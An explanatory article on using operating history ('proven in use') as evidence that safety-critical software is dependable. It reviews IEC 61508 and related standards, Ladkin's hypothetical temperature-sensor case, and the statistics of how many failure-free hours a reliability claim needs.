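# Proven in use: operating history as evidence that software is dependable

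## What operating history is offered as evidence for

Operating history is the record of how long, how and where a given version of a piece of software has run, and of every failure in that time. Developers, assessors and regulators use it as evidence that the software is dependable enough for safety-critical work, such as shutting down a reactor or reporting the temperature inside a chemical plant. The most ambitious form of this argument, known in safety standards as "proven in use", is that the operating history meets a standard's conditions for showing that the software is fit for a safety function without the full evidence from development that would otherwise be required. Much of the discussion concerns IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety systems that rely on electronics and software.

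### Why anyone relies on history

Much safety-related software is older than the rules that now apply to it. The 61508 Association notes in *Legacy Systems Basic Principles for Safety* (2009) that modern standards give engineers a better benchmark than they may have had when they first installed such systems. Paperwork can also be missing for other reasons. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) mention process-control software widely used across Europe whose developers did not follow IEC 61508. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, add three commercial cases: an off-the-shelf component proposed for a safety system, a product certified under a different standard, and a product certified for a less demanding use than the one now intended.

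Buyers often cannot see inside these products. In *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)*, a research summary for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome describe the typical product as a black box with limited design documents and, often, extra functions that could interfere with the safety function. They still see good reasons to use it. Mass-market software cuts development cost and may be the only way to finish some systems in a practicable time. Wide use also tends to make a product more reliable, because users report faults and the developers correct them.

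The alternative to reusing software is to write it again. According to Electronic Design's *Clear SOUP And COTS Software Can Reliably Serve Safety-Critical Systems*, developing a complex system entirely in-house takes more time and carries far more risk than building on carefully selected components. New code also has no operating history and contains new faults. Bishop and colleagues note that every upgrade creates the same problem on a smaller scale. New functions bring new faults and have had almost no use, so a product that changes continuously may not become more reliable overall, and can even become less so. Their case for old software therefore applies only to software that has stopped changing.

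Claims of this kind can be very large. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, recalls working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission between 2008 and 2010 on a proposal from an American company and its partner. They argued that their software could be used in new power reactors because it had run for four or five decades without failing.

### Faults, failures and irregular timing

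A fault is a defect in the software, whether or not anything has ever triggered it. A failure is an event in which the running system does not deliver its specified service. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues that sets out the field's vocabulary, places an error between the two, as a wrong state inside the system that may or may not reach the outside. The paper calls a fault dormant until it causes an error, and active when it does. A clean operating history is a record without failures, but the software can still contain any number of dormant faults.

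(Strictly, as Schäbe and Braband insist, software does not fail at all; only a physical system running it can. "Software failure" is shorthand for a failure of the running system that a software fault brings about.)

Software doesn't wear out as hardware does, so its failures are systematic, meaning that a design or specification fault causes them and they recur whenever the same conditions recur. The IEC's online vocabulary, Electropedia, adds in its entry *systematic failure* (2015) that such a failure can be reproduced by deliberately applying those conditions. IEC 61508 attributes random hardware failures to physical degradation and classes every other failure of a safety-related system as systematic, according to the clauses quoted in Ladkin's *Systematic and random error in systems* (2018).

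Probability applies to software failures even though a program that gives a wrong answer on some input will do so every time until somebody removes the fault. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, attributes the randomness to the arrival of the inputs. Nobody knows when the plant, the pilot or the weather will next produce an input that reaches the fault, so even a deterministic program fails at irregular and unpredictable times. In practice, the timing is also irregular because some failures depend on conditions that are hard to observe, such as what other programs on the same computer are doing at that moment.

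Ladkin and Littlewood put this into a small piece of mathematics. Let *D* be the set of all possible inputs. For each input *d*, let Corr(*d*) be 1 if the program's output is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Corr never changes while the software stays the same, and that is the deterministic part. The uncertain part is the operational profile, meaning the set of inputs, sequences and conditions that the software meets, with how often each occurs. If Pr(*d*) is the share of demands on which input *d* turns up, then the probability that the program fails on a given demand is

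$$\text{pfd} = \sum_{d \in D} \Pr(d)\,\bigl(1 - \text{Corr}(d)\bigr)$$

A hypothetical program that fails on exactly one input would fail once in a million demands in a plant where that input is one demand in a million. In a plant where the input is one demand in a thousand, the same code would fail a thousand times as often. This is why Littlewood says that a reliability figure belongs to a product working in a particular environment, even though people speak loosely of the reliability of the product.

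According to a note in IEC 61508, which Ladkin also quotes, engineers can predict hardware failure rates with reasonable accuracy but cannot accurately quantify systematic failure rates, because the events leading to systematic failures are hard to predict. Yet an annex to the same standard offers guidelines for working out the integrity of existing software from operating experience, which requires quantifying systematic failures. Littlewood regards the note's contrast as very misleading. His argument that statistics can handle irregular failures seems right as far as it goes, but it holds only while the pattern of failures stays the same, and the note is a fair warning about cases where that pattern changes.

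### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 specifies how reliable a safety function must be using four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Each level corresponds to a band of tolerable dangerous failure rates. The standard uses two measures of failure because there are two kinds of safety function. Some act only on demand, like the system that shuts down a reactor, and are measured by their probability of failure on demand. Others run all the time, like the control loop that keeps a process within its limits, and are measured by their rate of dangerous failures per hour. In an example from Ladkin and Littlewood, a household fuse does both, since the same wire carries current continuously and breaks the circuit on demand.

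The instrument maker PR electronics puts the dividing line at one demand a year. Functions called on more often than that are grouped with the continuous ones and use the hourly measure. Abrahamsen (2010) gives the following bands. The last column is calculated from the highest failure rate each level allows.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Weakest hourly rate, as one failure in |
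|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours (about 11 years) |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours (about 114 years) |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours (about 1,140 years) |
| SIL 4 | below 1 in 10,000 | below 10⁻⁸ | 100 million hours (about 11,400 years) |

A SIL belongs to a safety function, and Abrahamsen objects to giving one to a single item such as a sensor. Software inherits its level from the function it helps to carry out. Ladkin and Littlewood explain that if nobody can separate the part that carries out the function from the rest of the program, the rest inherits the level too. Whether a failure is dangerous also depends on the surrounding plant. A missing temperature reading may be harmless in one place and lethal in another, and only an analysis of the whole system can show which.

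### How it was built, and how it has behaved

An assessor can look at how people built the software or at what it has done since. For new software, IEC 61508 relies heavily on the first. Ladkin and Littlewood find this odd, because each safety integrity level comes with a reliability figure, yet the standard doesn't require anybody to demonstrate that the software meets it. The standard instead recommends development methods, and recommends them more strongly at stricter levels.

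Inferring reliability from the development process is difficult, according to Littlewood, because hardly anyone has measured how reliable software from a given process turns out to be. Even plentiful measurements would describe only the average product of the process, and the software being assessed could be better or worse. He accepts that good practice is necessary for very reliable software but sees no evidence that it is sufficient. For the software in the main protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor, a well-resourced case, assessors had the development records, extensive testing and the largest static analysis (examination of the code without running it) that anyone had then attempted. The expert consensus was that this evidence supported a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, but not the original requirement of one in 10,000.

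Operating history is direct evidence of how software behaves in use, which is what one wants to know. It can also reveal errors in the specification that a formal proof would miss. A proof can show that a program matches its specification, but if the specification is wrong, the program will be wrong too. However, operating history doesn't explain why the software behaved as it did. It also covers only the inputs that arrived, whereas someone reading the code can at least ask what would happen with others.

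Operating history is commonly combined with other evidence. Bishop and colleagues give the example of DUST-EXPERT, an advisory program on handling explosive dusts that had to meet SIL 2. It depended on Microsoft Windows, a commercial Prolog system and a C++ compiler, and the main evidence for those products was their large user base and their suppliers' track record. The developers also listed what could go dangerously wrong with each product and set a defence against it, such as statistical tests and a separate analysis to catch faulty code from the compiler. Operating history was therefore one support among several, a much more modest role than the term "proven in use" implies.

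### A temperature sensor, and five premises

The bolder argument is easiest to examine in a single case, and Ladkin invented a hypothetical one in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (2013). At the time, the German national committee considered the standard's criteria for proven-in-use claims inappropriate, according to his *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* (2013).

A supplier makes a rugged industrial temperature sensor with a processor inside. It must deliver a temperature, to a stated accuracy and at stated times, to a port that the rest of the plant can read. Customers have used the sensor for years, including in safety functions. The supplier has gradually changed the software, and the current version, 1.4, has been in the field for only a year. About 100 units run this version. Together they have run for somewhat over half a million hours, and the supplier knows of no dangerous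 failure.

Now a new customer wants the sensor for a plant where its function must meet SIL 1, which means at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. The supplier would like to leave the software unchanged. However, some supporting chips have been discontinued, so the supplier has had to switch to a newer, "backwards-compatible" model. After studying the chip maker's verification records and its own driver code, the supplier is convinced that the new chips will behave as the old ones did. It then claims that version 1.4, which has run for half a million hours without a dangerous failure, will stay within the SIL 1 limit in the new plant.

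Between the record and that conclusion stand five premises.

1. Enough use. The failure-free hours are numerous enough to support the failure rate in the claim.
2. Complete failure records. Every failure that happened is in the record, including any that another breakdown masked.
3. Matching future use. The new plant will present the same inputs and conditions, in the same proportions, as the places where the history comes from.
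4. No time-dependent surprises. The chance of failure in the next hour does not depend on how long the software has been running, on what has built up in its memory, or on the date.
5. The same software. What will run in the new plant is what ran in the old ones.

The half a million hours are evidence for the first premise, and statistics determines how many hours are enough. For the second, the supplier relies on data it downloads from the sensors, so "no known failure" means "no failure" only if the sensors reliably record their own failures. Ladkin and Littlewood ask for perfect detection. For the third, the statisticians ask for an identical distribution of inputs, while IEC 61508, as Ladkin reads it, requires only "sufficiently similar" use.

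The fourth premise is easy to overlook because the total is so large. Half a million hours is 57 years, but it is an average of only about 5,000 hours, or seven months, for each of the 100 units, and no unit has run version 1.4 for much more than a year. A fault that takes two years of uninterrupted running to appear could not yet have appeared in any of them. The fifth premise is why the supplier counts only one year out of many. According to Schäbe and Braband, even a bug fix usually makes the software a different component for this purpose, so the hours on earlier versions do not count.

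More operating hours help with the first premise but do little for the others. Sensors that cannot log a certain kind of failure will also miss it in the second half-million hours. Assessors have told Ladkin that a sizeable number of developers just want to "put in the numbers" from their operating records and get a SIL. Ladkin and Littlewood think this generally won't work, because the conditions that would make the numbers meaningful do not hold.

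## What each safety standard lets operating history replace

The supplier of the temperature sensor can use its half a million hours of operation as evidence only if a clause in the relevant standard accepts operating history in place of other evidence, and the supplier meets that clause's conditions. These conditions differ a great deal between standards. Engineers have argued over the ones in IEC 61508 for more than a decade, and a new edition is about to change them again.

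### Three routes in IEC 61508

Part 3 of IEC 61508 covers software. In the 2010 edition, clause 7.4.2.12 gives developers three routes for reusing pre-existing software, often written for another purpose, in a safety function.

- Compliant development. The developer shows that the software's authors followed the standard when they wrote it.
- Proven in use, which the standard labels Route 2S. The developer relies on operating history.
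- Assessment of non-compliant development. The developer accepts that the authors worked in some other way, and examines the software and its records now to find out whether it is good enough anyway.

The choice depends mostly on whether the developer has the source code and design records. A company that kept them can try to have them assessed. The buyer of a black-box product usually has neither, so Route 2S may be the only option left.

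The introduction to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), a supplement to Part 3 numbered IEC TS 61508-3-1, describes a drafting defect in Route 2S. The 2010 text of Route 2S sets no conditions of its own for claiming that a program is proven in use. It refers the reader to clause 7.4.10 of Part 2, but Part 2 covers complete systems, including their hardware, and expressly excludes software.

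According to Ladkin, the 2010 edition's test is "sufficiently similar" use. This test suits hardware better than software. A relay in a slightly hotter cabinet will usually just wear out slightly sooner, but slightly different inputs can trigger a dormant fault in a program. Ladkin adds that the edition doesn't require the sensor's supplier to show that its replacement chips behave like the old ones.

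### The conditions in the 2016 specification

The 2016 supplement is a technical specification, which the IEC publishes when it can't get enough support for a full international standard or when the subject is still developing. The IEC wrote it to replace the text of Route 2S in a future edition. It applies only to safety functions at SIL 1 or SIL 2.

Its first condition is a description of the software that meets the same clause as a new program's safety requirements specification and also covers the previous use. Much old software has no such document, which is often why its owner wanted to rely on history. The IEC allows the developer to supply the missing documents later, as part of the file for the new safety function, but somebody still has to work out in detail what the program is supposed to do before its history can count.

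The next condition is the most demanding. The developer must list every combination of three things that will occur in the intended use, and must document that the software has already run with each of them:

- the input data;
- the order in which the plant calls on the software's functions;
- the timing within those sequences.

"Function" here means a function described in the requirements specification, such as "report the temperature", not a function in the code. "Input data" also includes data that the hardware generates internally, such as the results of its own diagnostic checks.

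The number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose a sensor distinguishes 1,000 temperatures, its hardware can report 8 diagnostic states, and the plant calls 5 functions in sequences of three. That makes 1,000 × 8 × 5³, or one million combinations, even ignoring timing. The specification suggests reducing the number with a mathematical partition of the inputs. If the developer can divide the temperatures into 4 ranges, the total falls to 4,000. This works only if the software treats all the readings within a range alike, which is hard to know without looking at the code, so for a black-box product the partition may be little more than a guess.

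Each combination must have occurred with the same relative frequency as it will in the intended use, and the developer has to justify that forecast in writing. The developer must also have evidence that the documentation is complete. Any combination outside the claim falls under a separate clause.

The developer also has to demonstrate that the hardware features on which the history depends, such as the processor, memory, clock and bus behaviour, are identical in the new use, as are the demand profiles. The developer must analyse and test the software together with the hardware on which it will run. For each test goal, the documents must include an estimate of how much confidence the testing gave and a demonstration that this level of confidence was appropriate. Under this specification, operating history can replace evidence of how the software was developed, but not testing.

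Even all of this may not be enough. According to one of the IEC's notes, hidden internal states can make a program behave differently when its inputs, sequences and timing are identical, and a further clause restricts the use of pre-existing software for that reason. According to another note, the demonstration may be difficult where the inputs are analogue data or a clock signal. Temperature is analogue, so this difficulty can arise with the usual example of a simple, well-tried device.

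### The sensor in its new plant

Ladkin argues for strict conditions by continuing his sensor example. In the old plants, the air was normally at about 100°C and 95% humidity. Occasionally something went wrong and the temperature rose to 500°C, with caustic substances in the air, but the operators then shut the plant down and inspected the sensors before restarting. The new plant reaches those extremes for a few hours every day. The sensor's specification allows for that, so an assessor accepts the two uses as sufficiently similar.

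The replacement chips are more sensitive to harsh conditions than the old ones. They send the processor more error signals, sometimes four at once. The software can handle error signals, but the memory set aside for logging them is too small, so the third burst of four overflows it and crashes the program. In the old plants, a restart had always cleared the log before it overflowed. In the new plant, the sensor fails dangerously about once every two weeks, roughly 300 times as often as SIL 1 allows.

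This claim would have failed several of the 2016 conditions. The extreme inputs had not occurred with the same relative frequency before. The error signals count as input data, and the history contained no run of bursts without a restart in between. The chips differed in ways that mattered, though the supplier had good reason to think they didn't.

Ladkin built the example to fail, so it can't show how often such failures happen. He told a system safety mailing list in his 2013 message that he wrote it because he knew of few examples that fitted assessments under the 2010 edition. But every step in it is ordinary: a discontinued part, a new customer with a harsher process, and a log file that nobody had sized for that process. None of these would alarm an assessor whose only test was "sufficiently similar".

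### The complaint that almost nothing qualifies

Industry objects that hardly anybody can meet conditions like these. Ladkin, who took part in the German discussions, reported a general feeling that the data requirements were "overwhelming". Most people involved thought it implausible that companies would have enough data of the right quality even for SIL 2.

His story of the sensor includes a version of this complaint, and he clearly sympathizes with it. After the crashes, the supplier separates the logging code from the code that measures temperature, then rewrites the logging code and formally verifies the measurement code. It sells 100 sensors with the new version 1.5 to plants like the one where the old version failed. A year later, it has excellent records of half a million failure-free hours in exactly the right conditions. Then a customer with a similar plant asks for the sensor at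 SIL 2.

For SIL 2, Ladkin puts the requirement at 3 million failure-free hours with 90% confidence, though the usual formula gives 95% for that many hours. The supplier is 2.5 million hours short and tells the customer to come back in two or three years. The customer goes to a competitor that logs far less but has used the recommended development methods and has hardware qualified to SIL 2. An assessor approves the competitor's sensor and is right to do so under IEC 61508.

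This is unfair to the careful supplier and probably bad for safety, since the customer ends up with the sensor that people know less about. But the unfairness doesn't show that the conditions on operating history are too strict, because half a million hours would be no better evidence of a SIL 2 failure rate under a more lenient standard. The outcome is unfair because a supplier who relies on history must demonstrate a failure rate, while one who relies on its development methods need not. A standard could also remove the imbalance by requiring more of the second supplier.

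People have tried to find something in between, and Ladkin sketches one such approach in the same essay. He models the program and its hardware as a Markov process, a machine that moves from state to state with a fixed probability for each move. Nobody can observe all the states directly, so he uses the sequence of functions the machine has carried out as a stand-in. The developer would estimate the probabilities from operating history and use them to calculate an upper limit on the rate of dangerous failures, perhaps without waiting for millions more hours of operation.

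Ladkin asks whether this would work but doesn't claim that it would. I expect the missing 2.5 million hours in his example would be a problem.

The records contain no dangerous failures, so any tighter limit has to come from the model's assumptions about how the machine moves between states, and those assumptions need evidence too. The 2016 specification includes sequences of functions, defined at the level of the requirements much as Ladkin had proposed, but they add to the documentation without reducing the operating hours required.

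Schäbe and Braband try to relax the conditions mathematically. They argue that earlier approaches led to very restrictive requirements because they relied on elementary probability, such as drawing balls from an urn. They instead use a limit theorem by Grigelionis. If a program contains many faults, each triggered rarely, at random and independently of the others, then the failures taken together approach a Poisson process, in which they arrive at a constant average rate. This holds even if the failures from each single fault follow some other pattern. In practice, the method still requires complete records of failures and periods of use, and an environment that is typical of the intended use and varies at random. These requirements are mostly the same as the sensor's premises.

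They want standards committees to make engineers' work as easy as possible by setting only these minimum requirements, while assessors check that developers meet them.

The theorem justifies assuming a constant failure rate within one environment, but it doesn't show that the rate will be the same in another. Schäbe and Braband accept this, and say that the environment must not change significantly. They require similar environments and the 2016 specification requires identical demand profiles, so their disagreement with it is narrower than it first appears. Ladkin's sensor shows how much can depend on the difference between similar and identical conditions.

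Some critics reject the statistics altogether. Two of them called it "flawed" to model software as a series of independent trials with a constant chance of failure, like repeated tosses of a coin. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that their examples break the constraints that any such model must satisfy. If he is right, the examples don't invalidate the statistics, but a developer whose software breaks the same constraints can't rely on them either.

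### The third edition

As of October 2026, the third edition of IEC 61508 is still unpublished. The final text of Part 3 was registered on 1 June 2026, according to DPS's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a catalogue entry from Albania's standards directorate. Another catalogue entry, Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, lists the part as in development, with voting due to close on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* forecasts publication in early 2027.

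The new Part 3 will fix the defect in Route 2S. According to Genorma, it incorporates the 2016 specification's requirements into its Clause 7, so the conditions for software will be in the part about software. It also extends them to "systematic capability" 3 and 4, which will remove the limit to SIL 1 and SIL 2. Systematic capability is a measure of confidence that a system avoids and controls systematic faults well enough, and its grades correspond to the four SILs.

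The hours needed rise tenfold with each level. At 95% confidence, SIL 3 takes about 30 million failure-free hours and SIL 4 about 300 million, or roughly 34,000 units running continuously for a year. A mass-produced device could reach that total, but it seems much less likely that anyone could keep complete failure records for all of them, or show that they all received the same mix of inputs as they would in the next customer's plant.

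The guidance on statistics is in an annex to Part 7. Ladkin and Littlewood described the 2010 version as sparse and sometimes misleading. The IEC has rewritten the annex in its 2025 draft of Part 7, a companion to the draft of Part 3 under the same general title, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025). The revised Annex D covers the statistical evaluation of software elements in service. It has tables of the failure-free demands and hours needed for a given confidence, a section on when operating history is an effective guide to future use, examples of difficulties with statistical models, and a section on Route 2S claims. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, it has new wording, explanations and examples. The annex is informative, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

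The imbalance that led Ladkin's supplier to lose its customer remains. The IEC draft of Part 3 lets a developer who has met all the standard's requirements claim the target failure rate without measuring it, while the annex on operating history has tables showing how many hours it takes to measure one.

The draft also gives operating history a smaller role in assessing support tools, such as compilers. A new annex on these tools has a section on the confidence that a tool's usage history can provide. The developers of DUST-EXPERT used their compiler's track record in a similar way, alongside other defences.

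### Process plants and railways

IEC 61511, the standard for safety systems in the process industries, has a related idea called "prior use", aimed at the plant's owner. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) describes the typical case as an instrument that the user knows well but that nobody has assessed under IEC 61508, for example by analysing its failure modes and their effects. The user's own experience can then replace that assessment.

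The user may delegate the work to a supplier but keeps overall responsibility. At a minimum, the Association expects a formal system for collecting reliability data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones, a way of judging the device's integrity from those data, and recorded hours of use. The user also needs evidence that the application is "clearly comparable", records of firmware revisions, evidence of the manufacturer's quality and configuration management, and proof that somebody reviews the data regularly. An owner who has run a sensor for ten years but recorded only when it was replaced would not meet these requirements. The Association calls them very demanding and advises users to study both standards before they start.

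Railway signalling has its own standard, EN 50129. To show high confidence by use at SIL 3 and SIL 4, the 2003 edition recommends a million hours of operation, at least two years' experience with different equipment, a safety analysis, and detailed documentation of changes, even minor ones. Schäbe and Braband, who quote this recommendation, note that the standard doesn't explain it further.

The table compares the rules for general industry, process plants and railways. Cars have separate provisions in clause 14 of ISO 26262-8, aircraft have them under "product service history" in DO-178C, and the nuclear industry has its own practice of accepting commercial-grade items.

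| Rule | What history can replace | How much history | What may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-3:2010, Route 2S | Evidence of compliant development | About 300,000 failure-free hours for SIL 1, according to Schäbe and Braband | Use must be "sufficiently similar", as Ladkin reads it |
| IEC TS 61508-3-1:2016 | Evidence of compliant development, at SIL 1 and SIL 2 only; testing is still necessary | Every claimed combination of inputs, sequences and timing, at the same relative frequency | Relevant hardware features and demand profiles must be identical |
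| IEC 61511, prior use | Assessment of the instrument under IEC 61508 | Recorded device hours, with safe and dangerous failures separated | Application must be clearly comparable; the user must record firmware revisions |
| EN 50129 (2003), SIL 3 and SIL 4 | The standard recommends history as a way to show high confidence | 1 million hours and at least 2 years | Minor changes, if documented in detail |

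A million hours without a failure, the railway figure, supports a rate of about one failure in 330,000 hours at 95% confidence. That is within the IEC 61508 band for SIL 1, and SIL 3 would need thirty times as much history. The million hours can therefore only supplement other evidence that the software is fit for SIL 3 or SIL 4.

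## How much failure-free operation a claim needs

Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free hours gives the highest failure rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence. A million failure-free hours therefore support a claim of at most about one failure per 330,000 hours. A supplier can also divide 3 by the failure rate it wants to claim to find how many failure-free hours it needs. The rule assumes a constant failure rate, which engineers dispute for software, and the most demanding claims require more hours than anyone could collect.

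### Where the 3 comes from

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of *L* failures per hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is then

$$P(\text{no failure in } T \text{ hours}) = e^{-LT}$$

Let *L* be the highest rate that the assessor will accept. A system that fails at exactly this rate could still get through *T* hours by luck, and the assessor wants that to be unlikely. Setting the chance at 5% gives

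$$e^{-LT} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{\ln 20}{L} \approx \frac{3.0}{L}$$

A system with a higher failure rate is even less likely to run for the required time without failing. For 99% confidence, the chance of passing by luck must be 1%, so the multiplier is ln 100, or about 4.6. For 90% confidence, it is ln 10, or about 2.3.

Suppose that software acts only on demand, and that each demand has an independent probability *p* of failure. The software completes *n* demands without failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5%, for 95% confidence, gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*. A claim of one failure in 1,000 demands therefore needs about 3,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence it needs about 4,600, the figure Littlewood gives.

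A continuously running program also answers demands, but at a high rate. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use this to get from the per-demand version of the rule to the hourly one. They note that control programs commonly read their inputs 10 to 100 times a second. If a program reads them *K* times an hour and fails on each reading with probability *p*, it runs for *t* hours without failure with probability (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*). For small *p* that is almost exactly e^(−*Kpt*), so the hourly failure rate *L* is *Kp*.

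Counting readings instead of hours therefore does not strengthen the claim. If the temperature sensor takes ten readings a second, its half a million hours contain 18 billion readings, which put an upper bound of about 1.7 in 10 billion on the chance of failure per reading. An hour contains 36,000 readings, so the hourly bound is 6 failures in a million hours, the same as 3 divided by 500,000.

The rule also treats 100 sensors running for 5,000 hours each as equal to one sensor running for 500,000 hours. This follows from the constant failure rate, and it lets a supplier add up hours across customers. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, lists this equivalence among the problems with relying on operating history alone.

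### What 95% confidence means

People easily misread the confidence level. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, give the usual definition of 95% confidence, which is that software worse than the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests. This describes the test procedure rather than any particular product. If 100 suppliers each submit software that just misses the limit, about five of the products will pass, and all five will be bad. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, describes 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software has the property claimed for it. This common description claims too much, because the chance that a particular product meets the limit also depends on how many of the products submitted were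 good.

Nearly 500,000 failure-free hours give 99% confidence that the software's mean time to failure is at least 100,000 hours. The textbook chapter *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* wrongly states that they may give 99% confidence that the software will run for 100,000 hours without a failure. A system with a mean of exactly 100,000 hours has only a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of running that long without failing.

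### When the record contains a failure

One failure doesn't make a record useless, but it does raise the number of hours. The formula that Analog Devices takes from the car industry's standard, ISO 26262, covers any number of failures *f*:

$$T = \text{MTTF} \times \frac{\chi^2_{CL,\;2f+2}}{2}$$

MTTF is the mean time to failure that the supplier wants to demonstrate, or 1/*L*. The other term is the value that a chi-squared variable with 2*f* + 2 degrees of freedom stays below with probability *CL*, the confidence level. Printed tables or a spreadsheet will give this value. With no failures and 95% confidence it is 5.991, and half of that is roughly the familiar multiplier of 3. Halving the value for other cases gives their multipliers.

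| Failures in the record | 70% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 / *L* | 3.0 / *L* | 4.6 / *L* |
| 1 | 2.4 / *L* | 4.7 / *L* | 6.6 / *L* |
| 2 | 3.6 / *L* | 6.3 / *L* | 8.4 / *L* |

The supplier has to choose the row before looking at the record. Suppose it plans to stop at 3/*L* hours but has one failure and carries on to 4.7/*L*. This gives a product exactly at the limit a second way to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. An assessor who sees only the final total and the single failure can't tell that the supplier changed its plan.

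Some engineers won't use the lower rows for software. An Analog Devices post reports that they consider any systematic failure unacceptable and think the developer should remove its cause and restart the count from zero. According to the post, this approach has many problems, including the difficulty of telling whether a field failure was systematic.

### Two tables that differ tenfold

Ladkin's 2015 paper and the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-7 both turn these multipliers into hours for each safety integrity level (SIL), but the standard requires ten times as many. Each level covers a tenfold band of failure rates. Ladkin calculates from the upper end, the highest rate the level allows, while the standard uses the lower end, as Analog Devices shows by reproducing the standard's figures for SIL 2. The standard's other rows below follow from the same calculation, with 10⁻⁹ as the lower end of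 SIL 4.

| Level | Upper end of band, 95% | Upper end, 99% | Lower end of band, 95% | Lower end, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300,000 hours | 460,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| SIL 2 | 3 million | 4.6 million | 30 million | 46 million |
| SIL 3 | 30 million | 46 million | 300 million | 460 million |
| SIL 4 | 300 million | 460 million | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

For functions that act on demand, Ladkin's figures at 95% confidence rise from 30 failure-free demands at SIL 1 to 30,000 at SIL 4, and calculating from the lower end again multiplies them by ten. Analog Devices explains the standard's demand figures by assuming one demand a year and rounding a year to 10,000 hours. (The post then turns 30 million hours into 30,000 demands, but the division gives 3,000, and so does 3/*p* at the lower end of SIL 2.)

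The difference has caused confusion. Schäbe and Braband cite IEC 61508 as requiring 300,000 hours at SIL 1, which is the upper-end figure.

Analog Devices suggests that the lower end may be used out of caution, or because the component is only one part of a safety function and should account for only about 10% of the failures allowed. The second reason is a good one, because a SIL applies to the whole function. A sensor that used up the entire SIL 1 allowance would leave nothing for the controller and the valve. But the right share varies between systems, and 10% is only a convention. An assessor who knows what rate the component has to meet can ignore both tables and divide 3 by that rate. For a target of 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, an example from the post that lies within the SIL 2 band, this gives about 5.7 million hours, compared with 3 million and 30 million in the tables.

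Half a million failure-free hours give 95% confidence that the sensor's failure rate is at most 6 per million hours, and 99% confidence that it is at most 9.2. SIL 1 allows 10 per million hours, so the sensor has enough hours by Ladkin's table at both confidence levels. The standard's table requires 3 million hours at 95%, and 100 sensors running day and night would need almost three more years to accumulate the missing 2.5 million.

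The margin is thin even on the lenient reading. One dangerous failure in the record raises the 95% bound to 9.5 in a million, which only just passes. Two raise it to 12.6 in a million, and the claim fails. A claim based on a failure-free record could therefore be invalid if two failures went unrecorded.

In 2013 Ladkin mislabelled the multipliers 3 and 4.6 as giving 90% and 95% confidence, an error his 2015 paper corrects. A SIL 2 claim calculated from the upper end of the failure-rate range actually needs 2.3 million failure-free hours for 90% confidence, so the supplier in his story was 1.8 million hours short rather than 2.5 million.

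### The car industry's 70%

ISO 26262 requires only 70% confidence, which lowers the multiplier for a failure-free record to 1.2. According to Analog Devices, a car supplier needs 12 million failure-free hours to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. At 95% confidence, it would need 30 million.

A lower confidence level lets more bad products through. At 70%, a product exactly at the limit has a 30% chance of passing by luck, compared with 5% at 95%. The same 12 million hours would support a rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ at 95% confidence. Two identical records can therefore look quite different if their failure rates are quoted without confidence levels.

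IEC 61508 uses the formula to show that systematic failures are rare enough, whereas ISO 26262 uses it for random and systematic failures together. A car supplier therefore also has to count failures caused by worn-out hardware.

### Whether software failures form a Poisson process

All these figures assume that failures follow one of two patterns. In a Bernoulli process, every demand has the same chance of failure, whatever happened on earlier demands. A Poisson process is the equivalent in continuous time. Both are memoryless. Ladkin and Littlewood explain that if the mean time to the next failure is *X* hours now, it will still be *X* hours after another hour without a failure.

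Ladkin challenges the assumption that failures form a Poisson process, using a case that assessors commonly meet. A client wants to run a SIL 3 function on a real-time operating system and has detailed logs of about 100 million failure-free hours, more than twice what Ladkin's table requires even at 99% confidence. Suppose the operating system has entered a sequence of steps that will inevitably make it fail within the next few microseconds, so its chance of failing in that interval is 1. Its chance of failing in the first few microseconds after start-up is about zero, because a system that failed then would have been useless. A Poisson process is memoryless and would give the same chance in both intervals, so the failures can't form one.

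This argument is less decisive than it looks, and Ladkin expects that somebody could find a way round it. Whether a system is memoryless depends on what an observer can predict from knowing only that it has not failed yet. Ladkin's observer also knows that the fatal sequence has begun. Anyone who doesn't know that has to average over all the states the system might be in, and a sequence lasting microseconds barely changes the average. A slow build-up, such as memory that fills over several months, would change it a lot.

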